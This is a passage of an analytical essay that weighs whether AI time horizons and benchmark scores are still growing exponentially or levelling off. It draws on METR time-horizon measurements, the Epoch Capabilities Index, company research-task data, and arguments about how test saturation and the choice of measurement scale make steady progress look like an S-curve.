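One model had exceeded the first curve's ceiling before the paper appeared. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls that the longest measured horizon in mid-January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues dated their paper February 5, but their data stop just before that model came out.

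*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons below, measured with the newer set of tasks. The last column shows the horizon's doubling time between each model and the one above it.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
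| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

On a logistic curve, each doubling takes longer than the last, but here the doublings got faster. The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 5 to 66 hours. Even at the bottom of that range, the horizon would have doubled every 4.7 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, faster than between GPT-4 and o1.

The tasks were also getting harder in a way the horizon doesn't capture. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier increase between GPT-4 and o1, yet their horizons grew faster afterward.

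In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander reproduces a chart that compares Ge and colleagues' curve with the next AI model released, which exceeded the forecast. This is a fair criticism of the first curve, but it doesn't refute the second model. Opus 4.6 was also above METR's seven-month trend, and the two forecasts did not diverge until July.

Ge and colleagues later presented the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The original title was a question, with the subtitle "A Competing Hypothesis". In the new abstract, they still claim that the inflection point has passed and call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts, but they don't mention Alexander's criticism or the newer models. The bolder title is hard to justify because the evidence for the claim had weakened.

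The idea behind the second model could still be partly right. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a forum post, attributes some of the recent speed to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. Once that spending makes up a large share of their computing budget, it can't keep growing so fast, and the post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which would still be growth rather than a plateau.

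### A test without enough hard tasks

To find where a model's success rate is 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. By early 2026, the best models were completing many of the longest tasks, so there were too few failures to estimate their time horizons precisely. This is why the range for Opus 4.6 is so wide. If we treat GPT-5's three-hour horizon as exact, the range allows any doubling time from 1.3 months, which would be an extreme acceleration, to about 7 months, which is the long-run rate.

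METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would look much like one with 200, so the test could not show a slowdown in that range.

This happened at an unlucky time for settling the dispute. A five-hour horizon in late November 2025, doubling every 131 days, would have reached 16 hours in early July 2026, almost exactly when the two forecasts diverge.

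METR has since added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and it published the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. This is the most direct evidence against a plateau in mid-2026.

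The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single round of testing, so they can't show whether the models are improving at such work.

### Other measures are still rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many tests, so it doesn't rely on METR's longest tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year.

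A steady rise in this index means that time horizons are growing exponentially, not by a fixed number of hours. Ramez Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) is that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

The first S-curve was already past half its ceiling when GPT-5 came out, so it left room for less than one more doubling. By the same rule, that is about five points on the index, but the index rose by 17. The rule comes from models that METR could measure and may not hold for newer ones, but it would have to be very wrong for the curve to fit.

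Progress in Anthropic's models may even have sped up. METR examined the company's internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

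That figure calls for caution because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, so its acceleration isn't necessarily an acceleration at the frontier. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The figure also depends on models that the public can't use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Results from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. On either reading, Anthropic's models have kept improving.

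### Why test scores always look like S-curves

Most AI tests report the percentage of tasks a model completes, so scores can't exceed 100%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon come close to this maximum and researchers have to write a harder test. Scores on the new test aren't comparable with those on the old one, so there is no long trend to follow.

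A score can level off even if ability grows at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose a test consists entirely of one-hour tasks, and a model's odds of completing one double whenever its time horizon doubles:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 11% | – |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 20% | 9 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 33% | 13 |
| 3 | 1 hour | 50% | 17 |
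| 4 | 2 hours | 67% | 17 |
| 5 | 4 hours | 80% | 13 |
| 6 | 8 hours | 89% | 9 |
| 7 | 16 hours | 94% | 5 |

The horizon grows exponentially from the first row to the last, but the score follows an S-curve. Anyone who saw only the scores would think progress slowed after the fourth doubling. A levelling score is therefore evidence that a test has become too easy, and finding out whether the models have stopped improving requires a harder test.

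### How well does AI do on real research?

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score them automatically, that they don't involve other AI agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes. Progress on such tasks could continue while progress on messier work stalls.

Data from inside AI companies can help check whether progress has begun to level off. According to Naam, AI systems at Google succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times the OpenAI figure.

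That gap doesn't show that progress is levelling off. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months. METR also expected some gap, because specialists can do its tasks up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it tested.

Naam's claim about the growth rate is more relevant. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In a November article using newer data, he wrote that the 80% horizon grew from June to October, but much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's trend had predicted.

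OpenAI's newer figures don't look flat. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success double each time the horizon doubles, as in the table above, these gains correspond to a horizon that doubles every 4.6 months for the shorter tasks and every 3.8 months for the longer ones. That is close to the trend on METR's tests.

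Both readings could be correct, because Naam looks at a higher success rate and a shorter period. AI may be getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones. The figures come from the company itself, and results vary a lot by type of work. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

### The same progress on different scales

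Better data alone can't settle the dispute, because the answer depends partly on the scale used to measure progress, as it does for chess programs. For example, the inflection point that Ge and colleagues found depends on measuring the horizon in minutes. The logarithm of the same S-curve has no inflection point and bends downward from the start.

Ord gives a more extreme example, using the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose mistakes happen at random and any mistake ruins the task. A system that completes an hour of work without a mistake 90% of the time has a 50% time horizon of 6.6 hours (log 0.5 / log 0.9). At 99% reliability the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9% it is 693 hours. On a chart, reliability would rise by nine percentage points and then by less than one, which looks like a plateau, even though the horizon grew about tenfold each time.

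At 100% reliability, the horizon would be infinite. Ord compares this to the infinity that appeared in the physicist Karl Schwarzschild's equations at the edge of a black hole. That infinity turned out to come from his choice of coordinates.

Which scale matters depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether AI can do a one-hour job without supervision should look at reliability, which cannot improve past 100%. Someone who wants to know how soon AI could carry out a month-long research project should care more about the horizon.

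The data are good enough to reject the S-curve with a ceiling of about four and a half hours. They show no slowdown at the frontier up to autumn 2026 on tasks that a computer can check. But they can't rule out a much higher ceiling, or a slowdown that began too recently to see. For work that depends on judgment, nobody yet has a long enough record to say how fast AI is improving. The clearest sign of a slowdown would be longer doubling times on a test that the best models still often fail. METR's longer tasks may now make it possible to detect this.
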